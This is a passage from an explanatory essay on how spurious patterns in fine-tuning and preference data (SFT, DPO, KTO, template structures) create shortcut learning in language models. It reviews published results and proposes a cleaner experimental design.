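In 2022, researchers could contrast fine-tuning for one task with prompting a model that had only been pretrained. Most people today prompt models that developers have already fine-tuned at large scale, first on instructions with good answers and then on preferences or rewards. This training covers many tasks at once, so an artifact in the data could affect answers to questions unrelated to the examples that contained it. GRASP and inoculation prompting are attempts to limit this spillover.

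*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares three methods for this later training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and KTO uses answers marked individually as good or bad. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of the paper's three Llama models when 10% or 90% of the training data contains a spurious pattern.

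| Task | Pattern in the good answers | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Questions about a passage | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Maths problems | Result is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Maths problems | Contain a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |

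An unnecessary date or word made little difference with any method. Scores fell much more when nearly all the good answers were "no answer". This hurt supervised fine-tuning most, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell furthest, from 47.2% to 7.0%. Yet supervised models did better on maths when more of the training problems had small answers, and the researchers don't explain why.

DPO's scores changed least, but this may be because it changed the models less. The researchers trained for one pass through the data with DPO, but for three with supervised fine-tuning, which also used a learning rate almost seven times as high. A method that barely changes the weights will preserve both good and bad behavior, much like Utama and colleagues' penalty. The results also don't include the models' scores before this training, so you can't tell whether a model trained on the 90% data was worse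 than one left alone, which is the comparison Schwartz and Stanovsky's proposal requires.

DPO and KTO learn here from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for them, which could expose it to a wider range. But the 2023 follow-up to Lovering and colleagues' work found that models trained on rewards still favour features that are easy to extract.

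Instruction data can contain subtler patterns than a repeated answer. Developers often make it by putting existing datasets into a fixed set of templates, so each subject can end up with its own sentence structures. A model might learn to recognise the subject from the structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning.

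They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. The models got 92–94% right when a fact appeared in its usual structure, but only 40–51% in the structure of another kind of fact. When they kept the usual structure and replaced important words with their opposites, the models still gave the original answer at least 90% of the time. Replacing those words with random ones reduced this to 13–24%, so structure alone wasn't enough.

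The drop when the structure changes is hard to interpret because the sentences were deliberately vague. In one, the first item has only "a fundamental association" with the second. If the first item is Paris, "France" is just one of many reasonable answers. Apart from the item's name, the structure was therefore the main clue to which fact was meant.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same effect in existing models, using sentiment questions from a large instruction dataset. They replaced words in the question templates with synonyms. OLMo 2 7B, which had trained on this dataset, got 85% right with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o got 69% and 36%. But they counted a template as familiar for an input if the model had answered that input correctly with the template's original wording, and unfamiliar if not. A model that fails with one wording will often fail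 with a similar one, so a gap would appear even if the model had learned nothing about sentence structure.

They call the GPT-4o results speculative partly because OpenAI hasn't said whether the model trained on this dataset. They also didn't test reasoning models. The experiments show that fine-tuning can create a link between structure and subject, but they are weak evidence that such links cause many errors in the models people use.

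### Which versions of the claim survive

Fine-tuning on more data does not always make a model rely more on shortcuts. RoBERTa-large did better on HANS after training on all of MNLI than it did with no training, and larger OPT models improved on HANS as they got more examples. The content of the extra data seems to matter more than the amount. More data can help if they include enough counterexamples, but data that mostly repeat a narrow pattern can make the model lose abilities it already had.

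A model can't learn artifacts from a dataset it never trains on, but it can still pick up artifacts from its pretraining data, instruction data or prompt. One practical advantage of prompting is that a user who finds a misleading example can replace it without retraining the model.

The rule of thumb also remains reasonable for many tasks. In Min, Yang and Wein's tests, GPT-4o with only an instruction beat a fine-tuned BERT on both MNLI and HANS, so someone who needs a good NLI system may have little reason to fine-tune a small model on MNLI unless cost matters. The comparison can't show that avoiding fine-tuning caused the improvement, because GPT-4o is a far more capable model and OpenAI had already fine-tuned it on data that outsiders can't inspect.

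A fairer test would fine-tune copies of one recent pretrained model on training sets ranging from a few examples to several hundred thousand. Researchers would keep the share of counterexamples fixed in some series of training sets and vary it in others. They would evaluate each copy, along with the original model given a prompt, on both ordinary and out-of-distribution tests. None of the studies above does all of this, so they can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its contents.
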